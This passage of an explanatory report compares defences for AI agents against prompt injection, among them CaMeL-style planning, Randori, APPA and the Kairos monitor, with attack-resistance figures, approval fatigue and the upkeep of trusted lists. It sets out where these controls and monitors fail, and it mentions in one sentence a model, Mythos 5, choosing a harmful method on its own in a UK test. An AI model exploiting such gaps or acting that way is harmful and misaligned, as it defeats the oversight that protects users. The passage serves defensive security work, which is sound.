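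Randori, the agent in *The LLMbda Calculus*, practises in an artificial environment until its program works. Its planning model can mark selected untrusted values as acceptable before it receives any real outside data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 per cent of the ordinary banking tasks, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. *APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted way to continue when a data rule blocks a step. It completed 64.2 to 91 per cent of tasks in its tests, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

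*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the original design to agents that operate a computer screen. The planning model writes the branches of its program in advance, and a quarantined model interprets the screenshots. Planning in advance suits predictable tasks better than exploratory ones. Hempel and colleagues found that agents whose defences fix the plan in advance completed almost no work on open-ended tasks.

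Data-flow controls are also poorly suited to a model that chooses a harmful method on its own, as Mythos 5 did in the UK test. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and relies on the planning model to turn it into a reasonable program. Its policies can block some bad steps even in a corrupted plan, but only if someone has written a policy that covers them.

### Failed tasks, approvals and upkeep

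An operator whose agent keeps failing may loosen the rules until it works, so a design's average success rate affects its security as well as its convenience. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving sensitive tools to specific agents can reduce the work lost to data-flow rules. This could help large companies, but the accountant may have only one agent.

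Another way to avoid failed tasks is to ask a person for permission. Meta's rule depends on this whenever an agent needs all three properties and no other reliable check is available. But if an agent asks too often, its user learns to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this danger to attacks in which criminals send someone so many login requests that the person eventually approves one.

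Suppose the accountant's agent asks him to approve 40 messages a day, or 200 in a working week. If one message in 2,000 is harmful, he will see one about every ten weeks, after approving nearly 2,000 good ones. He could easily miss it. Asking only about unusual messages would reduce the load, but that would require another check to determine which messages are unusual.

NIST mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a series of actions in advance, as one way for an agent to ask for approval less often. It also warns that an agent's requests for help can lead a user to hand over a password.

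All these boundaries need upkeep, though not equally. A firewall that blocks every outside connection needs no list of clients, but if a policy allows messages only to trusted recipients, someone has to update the list whenever the accountant gains or loses a client. CaMeL also needs a description of the data each tool returns, because its planning model has to write the program before it receives any of that data. Peters-Gill and colleagues regard this as a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools, but many companies keep changing their tools.

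Kairos works outside the agent, so a new version of the agent doesn't require a new monitor. Its operator still has to keep the lists of trusted sources and sensitive data up to date. If a list is outdated, Kairos can block a new client's legitimate request or continue to treat a supplier as trusted after an intruder has taken over its account.
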